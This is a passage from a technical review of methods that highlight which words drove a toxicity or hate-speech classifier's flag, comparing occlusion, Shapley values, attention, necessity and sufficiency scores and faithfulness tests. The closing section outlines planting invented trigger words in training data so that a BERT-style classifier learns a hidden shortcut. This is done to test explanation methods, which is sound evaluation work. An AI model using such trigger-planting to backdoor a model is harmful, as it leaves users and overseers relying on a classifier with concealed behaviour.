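Here *x* stands for the numbers that represent the post, *b* for those that represent the baseline, and α for the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. For the curve above, the method gives the full 0.993. The program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, then sums the results for each word's numbers. The contributions add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's.

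For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros, which corresponds to no real word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the classifier gives it a score near zero. The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. Suppose a classifier multiplies two inputs, so that it flags a post only when both are present. If both are absent from the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the baseline already contains one of them, the other gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey, who use this example, regard both results as correct answers to different questions.

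Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

### Attention weights

In each layer, BERT and similar models compute new numbers for each word by mixing the numbers for all the words, in proportions set by attention weights. Because the models already compute these weights, displaying them as highlights takes almost no extra computation, and for some years many researchers treated them as a guide to which words mattered.

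Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different sets of weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion, that attention predicts a word's importance only noisily. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found that the words with the highest weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but they often had to remove many words before the decision changed.

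Wiegreffe and Pinter partly defended attention as a way to explain a classifier's decisions. They found that on some datasets a classifier did about as well with all its attention weights equal, so attention could hardly explain its decisions there. But when they moved the learned weights into a simpler network, it did significantly better than without them, which suggests that the weights contained real information about the words. Their experiments used an older type of network than BERT.

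A later technique, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how words affect the final output. Sarpong and Commey still regard attention as at best a partial explanation, because it shows where the model took information from but not how that information affected the score. For example, a word with a high attention weight can lower the score.

### Sampling and Occlusion

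Jin and colleagues addressed a weakness of ordinary occlusion, which measures a word's effect only next to the words that happen to surround it. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the neighbours as well. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it proceeds as follows:

1. Keep "very" and let a small language model propose other words for the positions around it.
2. Score the new sentence with "very" in it.
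3. Replace "very" with a blank placeholder and score the sentence again.
4. Repeat this with other neighbours and average the differences.

For *K* sets of sampled neighbours, the score of a phrase *p* is

φ(p) = (1/K) × Σ [ f(text with p and new neighbours) − f(same text with p blanked out) ]

Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced ten words neighbouring the phrase being scored, which can be a single word or half a sentence. The score estimates the phrase's typical effect across many contexts, so it is closer to a general fact about the classifier than the other scores are. Kennedy and colleagues chose it for this reason, using it to compute their average word scores and to retrain their classifier.

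This method handles redundant insults better. If none of the sampled neighbours contained another insult, "pathetic" would score 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83, and so would "moron". These add up to 1.66, more than the classifier's maximum score, because the method does not divide one total among the words. But the sampling model may generate a new insult alongside "pathetic", which would shrink the measured effect again.

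In tests on film reviews with BERT, the method's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.41 for ordinary occlusion. The scores therefore look clearly more sensible to people, but the correlation doesn't establish whether they match what BERT actually used.

### Models that select a passage first

All these methods explain an existing classifier. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) instead built a classifier that produces its own highlights. One network selects some of the words in a comment as the highlight, and a second network scores the comment from those words alone.

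The basic design, by Lei and colleagues, rewards the selecting network for keeping the passage short. If one insult is enough for an accurate score, the network isn't rewarded for including another. In the invented post, it could select "pathetic" and leave out "moron", since 0.93 is almost as good as 0.95. Carton and colleagues object that such a highlight could mislead the comment's author, who might infer that the rest was acceptable. In their test collection, 29% of the comments with a personal attack contained more than one.

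They added a third network, the adversary, which tries to detect attacks in the words that the first network left out. The selecting network then learns to minimise

(score − label)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₁λ₂ × (breaks between selected and unselected words) + λ₃ × (adversary's score − its score for an empty text)²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the next two favour short, continuous passages. The last term is small when the adversary gets no useful information from the leftover words, so every insult should end up in the selection. The λ values weight the terms.

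The adversary could have used the gaps themselves to predict attacks, because a text with many gaps probably contained one. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the patterns of gaps between comments in half of the training examples. They also fixed the score for an empty selection at 0.05, whereas an ordinary network would start near 0.5, so the network could leave a harmless comment entirely unmarked.

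Carton and colleagues trained the model on about 100,000 Wikipedia comments and compared its selections with passages that 40 students had marked.

| Source of the highlights | Highlighted words that students also marked | Students' words that it highlighted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 62% | 12% | 20 |
| LIME on a neural classifier | 29% | 39% | 33 |
| Basic passage-selecting model | 38% | 52% | 44 |
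| Model with fixed default and adversary | 48% | 58% | 53 |
| Individual students against the majority | 62% | 57% | 55 |

The final model agreed with the students almost as well as they agreed with one another, and it classified comments about as accurately as a network given the whole text. Most of the gain over the basic model came from the fixed default. The adversary helped only modestly, partly because the basic model already selected more text than it needed. When Carton and colleagues removed passages from its selections one at a time, 65% were unnecessary.

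The selecting network reads the entire comment, and the design does not show why it selects one passage over another. A platform also has to train such a model from the start, so it cannot use this approach to explain a classifier it already runs.

### From scores to marks on a screen

The choice of scoring method affects what a reviewer sees. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they ranked the words identically. Display choices can also hide or exaggerate differences between the scores.

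Marking words as either highlighted or not requires a cut-off score. With a cut-off of 0.1, occlusion marks nothing in the invented post, while Shapley values mark both insults. Shading needs no cut-off, but it does need a scale for turning scores into shades. A tool could reasonably make the highest-scoring word in each post the darkest, but then occlusion's two scores of 0.02 would look the same as Shapley's two scores of 0.425. A fixed scale for all posts would show the difference. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report whether they normalised, clipped or thresholded the scores before displaying them.

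Designers must also decide how much text a tool should mark. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) prepared three versions of the highlights for an experiment. The full version marked every passage their passage-selecting model chose. The partial version marked only the passage that gave the most accurate score by itself, and the keyword version marked single words such as "morons". The keywords came from a separate word-weight model trained on the same comments, so they may not have been the words the main classifier used.

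People tend to mark phrases rather than single words. When the students in the 2018 study marked "Get a job, you hippie" followed by an insulting noun, most marked the whole sentence, although the noun alone would arguably have been enough. Single words are quicker to read, but highlighting only those words separates an insult from the context that shows whether it is a quotation, a joke or an attack.

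Some words count against a flag. In "A man on the bus called me a stupid cow", a good classifier might lower the score because of "called me". If the tool highlights only words that raise the score, the reviewer sees "stupid cow" highlighted and cannot tell that the classifier took the quotation into account. Ribeiro and colleagues used two colours to show which way each word counted. Their example classifier sorted online messages into Christianity and atheism, and the display marked words in green or magenta according to the topic they supported, with a bar chart of the strongest words beside the text. A second colour gives the reviewer more to interpret, and it is useful only if they know that the colour shows a word's effect on the score, not whether the word is acceptable.

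Tree diagrams show how the effect of words changes as they combine. Jin and colleagues put single words at the bottom, joined them into phrases further up, and coloured each phrase red for positive or blue for negative. In one negative film review, "a breath of fresh air" was coloured as positive. Kennedy and colleagues drew similar trees for a wrongly flagged text before and after retraining their classifier. The trees could show an engineer whether "black" raises the score by itself and whether the surrounding phrase lowers it again.

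Jin and colleagues asked people to rank tree displays by how much each would make them trust the model. Trees from Sampling and Occlusion ranked significantly higher than those from two alternative methods. But a display that increases trust may not help people find the model's mistakes. A complete two-way tree for 20 words also has 39 nodes, and a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post could hardly study it.

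An unflagged post may contain nothing to highlight, and the passage-selecting model usually leaves it blank. Carton and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that the only evidence for leaving a post unflagged is the absence of evidence for flagging it. The other methods still give every word a number, so a tool that rescales each post separately would colour the strongest word even in a harmless greeting. A blank display may mean that the classifier found nothing, or that the tool used occlusion on a post with two redundant insults.

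Interactive tools let the user test such a case. RECAST (Wright and colleagues, 2021) is for people writing comments. It marks the words that a toxicity classifier reacts to, suggests alternatives, and shows how a change affects the score. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (Tenney and colleagues, 2020) is for engineers. It runs in a browser, displays word scores from several methods, and lets the user edit a text and run the model again. With either tool, somebody puzzled by the blank display could delete "pathetic" and see a score of 0.93, then delete "moron" as well and see 0.10.

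### Large language models behind an interface

Platforms and researchers can often use a large language model only through a company's interface, which accepts text and returns an answer. They cannot see the model's gradients or attention weights, but they can change the text and submit it again. The table gives the cost of explaining one 20-word post.

| Method | Access it needs | Work for a 20-word post |
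|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output only | 21 calls |
| Sampling and Occlusion, single words | Output only, plus a small language model | 800 calls |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | Output only | About 2,000 calls |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | Output only | 5,000 calls |
| Exact Shapley values | Output only | 1,048,576 calls |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
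| Attention weights | Internal weights | One run |

Every call must include the instructions and the policy as well as the post. If these take up 1,000 tokens (the units in which companies charge for text), LIME uses about five million tokens on a single post and occlusion about 21,000. Explaining all 28,800 flags in the earlier example with LIME would take 144 million calls. Even a decision model that takes 50 milliseconds per call would need about four minutes to make 5,000 calls one after another, so methods that need this many calls suit an engineer studying a few posts better than a reviewer with a queue.

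Some interfaces return only "Yes" or "No", without a probability, and this changes the word scores. With a threshold of 0.7, the invented post gets "Yes" if either insult is present and "No" if neither is. Occlusion then gives both words a score of zero, because removing just one never changes the answer, while Shapley values give each word 0.5. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. The user can ask several times and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score, but with ten repetitions, every method needs ten times as many queries.

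What counts as the input is also less clear. A moderation prompt may contain the account's biography and recent posts. If the method alters only the words of the flagged post, it cannot show that the biography changed the decision. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, citing the cost, the randomness of the answers and uncertainty over whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents. Their literature search stopped at the end of 2024, so it may have missed recent progress.

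Larger units require fewer model calls. If a tool treats a post as four phrases, there are only 16 combinations, so it can calculate exact Shapley values with 16 calls. Adding the biography as a fifth unit would bring this to 32 calls. The reviewer would learn which part of the input raised the score, but not which word within it.

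## Whether a word was needed for a flag, or enough for it

A highlighted word can be important to a flag in two ways. It is necessary if changing it removes the flag. It is sufficient if keeping it preserves the flag, however the rest of the post changes.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" attacks no protected group, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. A classifier will flag harmless remarks about women if the word is sufficient for a flag, and may flag remarks like "I hate oranges" if the word is unnecessary.

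Many words have high necessity but low sufficiency. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning but doesn't determine that meaning by itself. A classifier should use such a word, and doing so is a mistake only if it ignores the surrounding words.

### Estimating the two scores

Balkır and colleagues define both scores as probabilities over texts similar to the post:

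necessity = P(no flag after changing the word | the text has the word and a flag)

sufficiency = P(flag after inserting the word | the text has neither the word nor a flag)

Both definitions involve an intervention, in which the researcher changes the word and leaves the rest alone. Comparing posts that contain "Muslims" with posts that don't would mix the word's effect with the effect of insults that often accompany it.

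Finding enough similar texts for every word would take too long, so the method makes altered copies of the post:

1. Mask a random set of words. The set includes the word under study when estimating necessity, and excludes it when estimating sufficiency.
2. Fill each gap with a phrase of one to seven tokens from a language model.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record whether it flags the copy.
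4. For necessity, take the weighted share of copies that lost the flag. A copy with *k* changed words has weight 1/k, because those words share the credit.
5. For sufficiency, take the weighted share that kept the flag and subtract a baseline prediction. If the post has *n* words, a copy has weight 1/(n − k), because the n − k surviving words share the credit.

To save time, the procedure does not enforce the conditions after the bar in the formulas. Here is a small example for "women" in "I hate women", with invented decisions by the classifier:

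| Score | Altered copy | Weight | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | "I hate surprises" | 1 | No |
| Necessity | "I hate crying" | 1 | Yes |
| Necessity | "I enjoy football" | 1/2 | No |
| Sufficiency | "They hate women" | 1/2 | Yes |
| Sufficiency | "I met women" | 1/2 | No |
| Sufficiency | "We are women" | 1 | No |

Necessity is (1 + 1/2) / 2.5 = 0.6. With a baseline of zero, sufficiency is (1/2) / 2 = 0.25.

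### What to put in the gaps

Balkır and colleagues trained their filling model, a version of GPT-2, on 130,430 texts that annotators had labelled as harmless. A model trained on all kinds of posts might surround "Muslims" with insults. The classifier would then correctly flag the copy, and "Muslims" would look sufficient for the flag even though the insults had caused it.

Deleting words or replacing them with blank placeholders takes less computation but, like occlusion, gives the classifier unfamiliar texts. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the classifier's output on such texts depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start its training,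 whereas readers expect the explanation to reflect what the classifier learned.

When Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways, filling the gaps with a language model often left the classifier's accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method did. They took this as a sign that the altered texts were unlike the classifier's training data, but fluent replacements can also lower accuracy by changing what the sentence means.

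Another problem, identified in *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021), is that BERT can put back the word that was removed. In "a good stepping stone", it guesses the missing "stepping" with a probability of 98%, so the filled copy is nearly always identical to the original, and "stepping" scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Pham, Bui and colleagues found no evidence that BERT's fillers beat deletion for single words, but the fillers did improve LIME, which removes many words at once. The objection is weaker against Balkır and colleagues, who also change several words at once and chose their model because its fillers are more varied.

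They also repeated their experiment with blank placeholders. Average sufficiency scores changed by at most 0.01, but necessity scores fell by 0.03 to 0.35. The classifiers stayed in roughly the same order, so necessity scores are better for comparing classifiers than for judging one on its own.

### Sufficiency and harmless mentions of a group

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three public datasets, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences built from templates, using only sentences that the classifier had correctly flagged. They then checked how often it flagged neutral and positive sentences such as "I love Muslims".

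| Training data | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

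"Muslims" was close to sufficient for a flag in five of the six classifiers. "Women" scored lower in all but one, though still high in the two Vidgen classifiers. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, higher sufficiency went with more wrong flags, except in the two Vidgen results for women.

Part of this agreement comes from the design, because the sufficiency score measures how often a classifier flags "Muslims" in neutral text, and the harmless test sentences measure much the same thing. The score is still useful because it starts from a correct flag, so an engineer can discover the fault without first collecting wrong flags. But the percentages come from only 45 harmless sentences per group, and the two classifiers for each dataset learned from the same posts.

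SHAP, the Shapley-value method, gave "Muslims" nearly equal scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier 22%. The sufficiency scores differed much more, at 0.82 and 0.41. SHAP did better on "women", for which it gave the highest scores in the classifiers with the most wrong flags. LIME gave "Muslims" a score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, even though that classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

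### Necessity and abuse aimed at something else

The researchers expected low necessity to go with a different kind of false positive, in which abuse that targets no protected group is flagged. Their test sentences attacked unprotected groups ("Artists are parasites to our society"), individuals ("You make me sick") and objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower").

| Training data | Necessity of "women" | Necessity of "Muslims" | Unprotected groups: flagged | Individuals: flagged | Objects: flagged |
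|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 45% | 72% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 37% | 18% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 26% | 28% | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 40% | 61% | 0% |

The expected link between lower necessity and more flags holds at the extremes. The Founta abuse classifier has the lowest necessity for both words and the most flags in every category, while the Vidgen hate classifier has the highest necessity and almost no flags. The link is weak for the classifiers in between. The necessity of "women" is 0.82 for three classifiers, but they flag 15%, 28% and 61% of the attacks on individuals.

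Many of these flags are wrong only under a rule against hate speech. A classifier trained to detect abuse in general is right to flag "I will hurt you", so identity terms should be less necessary for its flags. They were less necessary in five of the six comparisons between hate and abuse versions, all except "women" in the Davidson pair. But even a general abuse rule shouldn't cover attacks on objects such as cauliflower, and the Founta abuse classifier flagged 37% of the attacks on objects.

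### Slurs, sarcasm and combinations

The next table applies the weights to four invented posts. It assumes that the method tries every possible set of changed words once, that the fillers never create a new reason for a flag, and that the baseline is zero.

| Post | Words that must be present for a flag | Word scored | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Move over, [slur]" | The slur | The slur | 1 | 1 |
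| "Nobody asked you, you pathetic moron" | Either insult | "pathetic" | 0.41 | 1 |
| "Great, another woman driver" | "great", "woman" and "driver" | "woman" | 1 | 0.10 |
| "Women belong in the kitchen" | "women", "belong" and "kitchen" | "women" | 1 | 0.14 |

A lone slur is both necessary and sufficient for a flag. If the platform's rule allows reclaimed or quoted slurs, a sufficiency of 1 is a fault, because the classifier will flag those uses too.

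With two insults, changing "pathetic" alone never removes the flag. Its necessity is 0.41 only because some copies also change "moron". Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a similar problem at an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks credit only for men. Alice has bad credit, so she would still be refused a loan if only her gender or only her credit changed, and testing one factor at a time would reveal no cause. They also cite Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other factors that must change before the outcome depends on this one. Each insult would get 1/2, because the other must change first.

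The scores for the sarcastic post are what one would hope to see from a classifier that recognizes the sarcasm. If "woman" were sufficient, the classifier would also flag "A woman drove me home". However, the filling model might replace "Great" with "Wonderful", which keeps the sarcasm and makes "great" look less necessary than it is. If the sarcasm depends on an earlier message in the conversation, changing words in this post cannot reveal that dependence.

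No single word in the kitchen post is enough for the flag, but three together are. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Anchors, a method that looks for a short list of words that together preserve the decision in a large enough share of altered texts. The search is approximate because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the length of the post. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) instead trains a classifier to produce a sufficient set of words along with its decision. In one negative review, a few words such as "don't" and "off" were enough to keep the prediction when blanks replaced everything else.

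A combination of words can also be enough for a flag when it shouldn't be. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, tested three classifiers on hateful sentences such as "[Group] are disgusting" and on sentences condemning such statements, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Over a wide range of thresholds, all three flagged most sentences of both kinds. The worst classifier's accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was 50%, no better than guessing.

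### Cost and test sentences

Balkır and colleagues generated 66,120 altered sentences from 120 short test sentences, or 551 per test sentence. This took about six hours on an ordinary processor, or roughly three minutes per test sentence, far longer than a moderator spends on a post. They could reuse the altered sentences for all six classifiers. They suggest using blanks for a quick first pass and fillers for closer study.

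Mihaila and colleagues needed only 20 altered copies per post when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the fillers. On a collection of hateful and offensive posts, their word scores matched people's markings much better than LIME's. But they tested only 50 posts, all of which the classifier had judged correctly, so we can learn little about wrong flags from the experiment.

Template sentences are a more serious limitation. They are short and usually place the identity term prominently, whereas a real post may mention a group once in a long complaint about something else. The choice of test sentences can change the result considerably. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model wrongly concluded that one sentence followed from another because they shared many words. The model avoided the mistake in 56% of cases on one test set and 94% on another. Testing whether a word is enough for a flag requires putting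 it in a new context, and the other words in that context can also affect the result.

### Language models

The classifiers in the 2022 experiment are old, and newer models seem less likely to treat an identity term as enough for a flag. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four large language models 421 HateCheck templates, changing only the group's name, and the differences between groups in wrong flags mostly disappeared. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at first seemed biased because it flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

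Alarming words may also have become less likely to trigger a flag on their own. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a model that screens requests to chatbots wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts it was tested on, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

Models still flag abuse that has no protected target. Wang and Song found 26 test sentences that all four models misjudged, and 24 of them were attacks on individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". They also found a fault that neither score was designed to detect. Hy4 Preview flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, so replacing one protected group's name with another's could remove a correct flag.

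In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) applied both scores to eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, the models rated the risk of 100 artificial prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had influenced them most. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. The researchers measured a passage's necessity by removing it, and its sufficiency by removing only the other risky passages.

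The necessity and sufficiency scores often ranked the named factors differently, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.87 depending on the model. The models' own rankings correlated somewhat more strongly with sufficiency (0.58 on average) than with necessity (0.43). The models named attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards most often, although harmful requests had more effect by both measures.

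Necessity again depended on the replacement. For the factor that the models ranked first, necessity averaged 0.71 when the researchers substituted a passage with a different kind of risk, but 0.31 when they substituted another passage with the same kind of risk. Similarly, "moron" would look unnecessary in the post with two insults if the filling model kept replacing it with "idiot".

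## Whether the highlight reflects what the classifier used

A highlight is faithful if it matches what the classifier used, and plausible if it matches the reason people would give. Suppose a classifier flags the post "The Muslim guy next door is a moron" almost entirely because of the word "Muslim". A highlight on "moron" would be plausible but unfaithful. The reviewer would see a sensible reason for the flag, and the engineer would get no hint that the classifier also flags "The Muslim guy next door is a dentist". A highlight on "Muslim" would be faithful but implausible, so the classifier's fault would look like a fault in the explanation method.

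Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that plausible highlights can help people label text, but an engineer looking for a classifier's faults needs faithful ones. Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people which words they would mark. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody knows exactly what a neural classifier used. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each of which detects only some kinds of unfaithful highlight.

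### Comparing highlights with human markings

In the HateXplain dataset (Mathew and colleagues, 2021), annotators judged whether English posts were hateful and marked the words that led them to each judgement. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) added similar markings for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts.

Two scores compare a highlight with the words that people marked. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of highlighted words that people marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the tool highlighted). The other score is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, and a ratio above 0.5 counts as a match. If people marked "you pathetic moron" and the tool highlights "pathetic moron", token F1 is 0.8 and the ratio is 2/3, which is a match. If the tool highlights only "moron", token F1 falls to 0.5 and the ratio to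 1/3, which is not a match.

Neither calculation involves the classifier, so both measure plausibility. In the post about the neighbour, a highlight on "moron" could get full marks even if "moron" had no effect on the classifier's score.

Results on toxic spans, the passages that make a text toxic, show the same thing. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested highlights on 2,533 Chinese texts with annotated spans. They used attention, LIME and integrated gradients to explain the same classifier, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

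| Source of the highlights | Highlighted characters inside an annotated span | Annotated characters that it highlighted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48% | 25% | 33 |
| LIME | 34% | 82% | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 76% | 37% | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, a separate language model | 64% | 90% | 75 |
| RoBERTa retrained with ToxiTrace | 70% | 84% | 78 |

Qwen3-8B's highlights matched the annotations far better than any of the three explanations of RoBERTa, even though Qwen3-8B was not involved in RoBERTa's decisions. Agreement with the annotations therefore does not measure how faithfully a highlight reflects what RoBERTa used.

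The rule for choosing which characters to highlight also affects the result. With gradient scores from the same ordinary RoBERTa classifier, highlighting the top 15% of characters gave an F1 of 43, while highlighting continuous high-scoring passages gave 55.

ToxiTrace changes the classifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, marks toxic passages in the training texts, starting from those to which the classifier is most sensitive. Further training then strengthens the classifier's gradients on the marked passages and weakens them elsewhere. This may well produce a better classifier, but the highlights explain the new classifier, not the one the platform was running before.

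Human markings also depend on instructions. Rehman and colleagues' annotators at first agreed only moderately to substantially (61% to 80%). After the researchers gave them more guidance and had them mark the posts again, the overall agreement scores reached 81 to 85 out of 100. Cultural knowledge matters too. One Hindi post translates roughly as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The human annotator marked "dogs" and the words for taking offence and barking, but the language models missed the last two.

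A more basic problem for research on wrong flags is that annotators mark no words in posts they judge harmless. A highlight on a wrong flag therefore has no marked words to match, so its score doesn't measure whether it shows the true cause of the flag.

### Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only those

A more direct test is to change the post and run the classifier again. Researchers remove the highlighted words in one version and everything else in another:

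comprehensiveness = score of the post − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score of the post − score of the highlighted words alone

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a single *word* has high sufficiency if text containing it stays flagged across many different contexts. Here, sufficiency is measured for the whole highlight with the rest of the text blank, and a low number is good. "Deletion score" and "keep-only score" are clearer names for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

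The invented post "Nobody asked you, you pathetic moron" scored 0.95 with both insults, 0.93 with either one and 0.10 with neither. If no other word has any effect, the two tests give these results:

| Highlighted words | Deletion score (higher is better) | Keep-only score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "pathetic" and "moron" | 0.85 | 0 |
| "pathetic" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Nobody asked" | 0 | 0.85 |
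| The whole post | 0.85 | 0 |

The highlight on "pathetic" alone does well on the keep-only test, which shows that the word is enough for a high score. It fails the deletion test because it leaves out "moron", which is also enough. A tool needs to pass both tests before anyone can conclude that it has found all the evidence.

Highlighting the whole post gives perfect results, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted words. Rehman and colleagues use the top five. Their Telugu posts average 6.5 words, so five words are most of a typical post, and a good keep-only score there is not very impressive.

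Both tests have the same weakness as occlusion, because the classifier may react to the gaps as well as to the missing words. Li and colleagues checked for this by masking randomly chosen characters, as many as they had masked in the highlighted passages. The average toxicity score rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. Masking the highlighted passages lowered the score, so the gaps alone don't explain that drop.

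Another solution is to train the model on text with gaps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. It was trained to restore hidden words, so it learned to treat a blank as carrying no information. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B is a general language model, so a platform would have to build a new classifier on it to benefit.

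### When plausible highlights do worse

Tests of faithfulness and plausibility can rank the same highlights differently. For one Hindi classifier that Rehman and colleagues had trained with human markings, their own method's highlights matched people's markings better than LIME's did (token F1 of 0.40 against 0.31). Their method also did slightly better on the deletion test (0.73 against 0.70) but slightly worse on the keep-only test, where lower is better (0.56 against 0.53). Across all the Hindi classifiers, the highlights that matched people's markings least well, with a token F1 of 0.28, had the best keep-only score, 0.21. This is weaker evidence because those highlights came from a different classifier.

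A masking experiment on HateXplain gives a clearer example. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) propose a method that looks for the dominant patterns in how a language model's internal numbers change from word to word. They compared it with integrated gradients and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, on three models they had fine-tuned to detect hate speech. To assess plausibility, they used lists of influential words written by GPT-4.1. To assess faithfulness, they masked each method's top-ranked words in hateful posts and measured how far the model's accuracy fell.

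| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: listed words found | Llama: fall in accuracy | Qwen3-4B: listed words found | Qwen: fall in accuracy | Mistral-7B: listed words found | Mistral: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 51% | 60% | 57% | 62% | 35% |
| PCA | 60% | 57% | 60% | 48% | 67% | 51% |
| DMDIntel | 64% | 46% | 64% | 44% | 65% | 45% |

DMDIntel found the most listed words on Llama and Qwen, but masking the words it chose disrupted both classifiers the least. Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently came first or second in the masking test, which these figures contradict. They attribute the result for integrated gradients to its narrow focus on toxic keywords and consider their own broader selection more complete. But if masking a few keywords disrupts the classifier more, the classifier probably relied on those keywords more. The extra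 words DMDIntel selects may help explain why a person would object to the post without helping to explain why the model flagged it.

No method was best on all three models. Integrated gradients ranked first on Qwen and last on Mistral, so an engineer could not use the results from one model to choose a method for another. The experiment also had no random-masking control like Li and colleagues', so part of each fall may come from the gaps left by masking rather than from which words were masked.

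### Scrambling the classifier's weights

Another test is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and calculate the highlights again. This erases what the classifier learned, so the highlights should change. If they stay much the same, they can't depend on that learning. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018.

A tool that highlights words from a fixed list of slurs would fail this test, because it would mark the same words however the engineer changed the classifier. Such a tool could still score very well against human markings. Carton and colleagues' keyword highlights would fail for a similar reason, because they came from a separate model.

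This test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that a method highlights the right words. A tool that picked words at random each time would also pass, because its highlights would differ after the scrambling.

### Planting a known shortcut

The best way to find out whether a method identifies the right words is to create a classifier for which researchers know the answer. Bastings and colleagues do this by planting a shortcut, an easy clue that lets the classifier ignore the rest of the text:

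1. Invent one or two marker words that appear nowhere in the training data.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the markers at random positions, and label each copy according to the markers alone. The copies enlarge the data by 20%.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both classifiers on texts in which only the markers determine the right answer.
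5. If the classifier trained on the enlarged data is almost always right and the other is right only half the time, calculate highlights for the former and see whether the markers rank highest.

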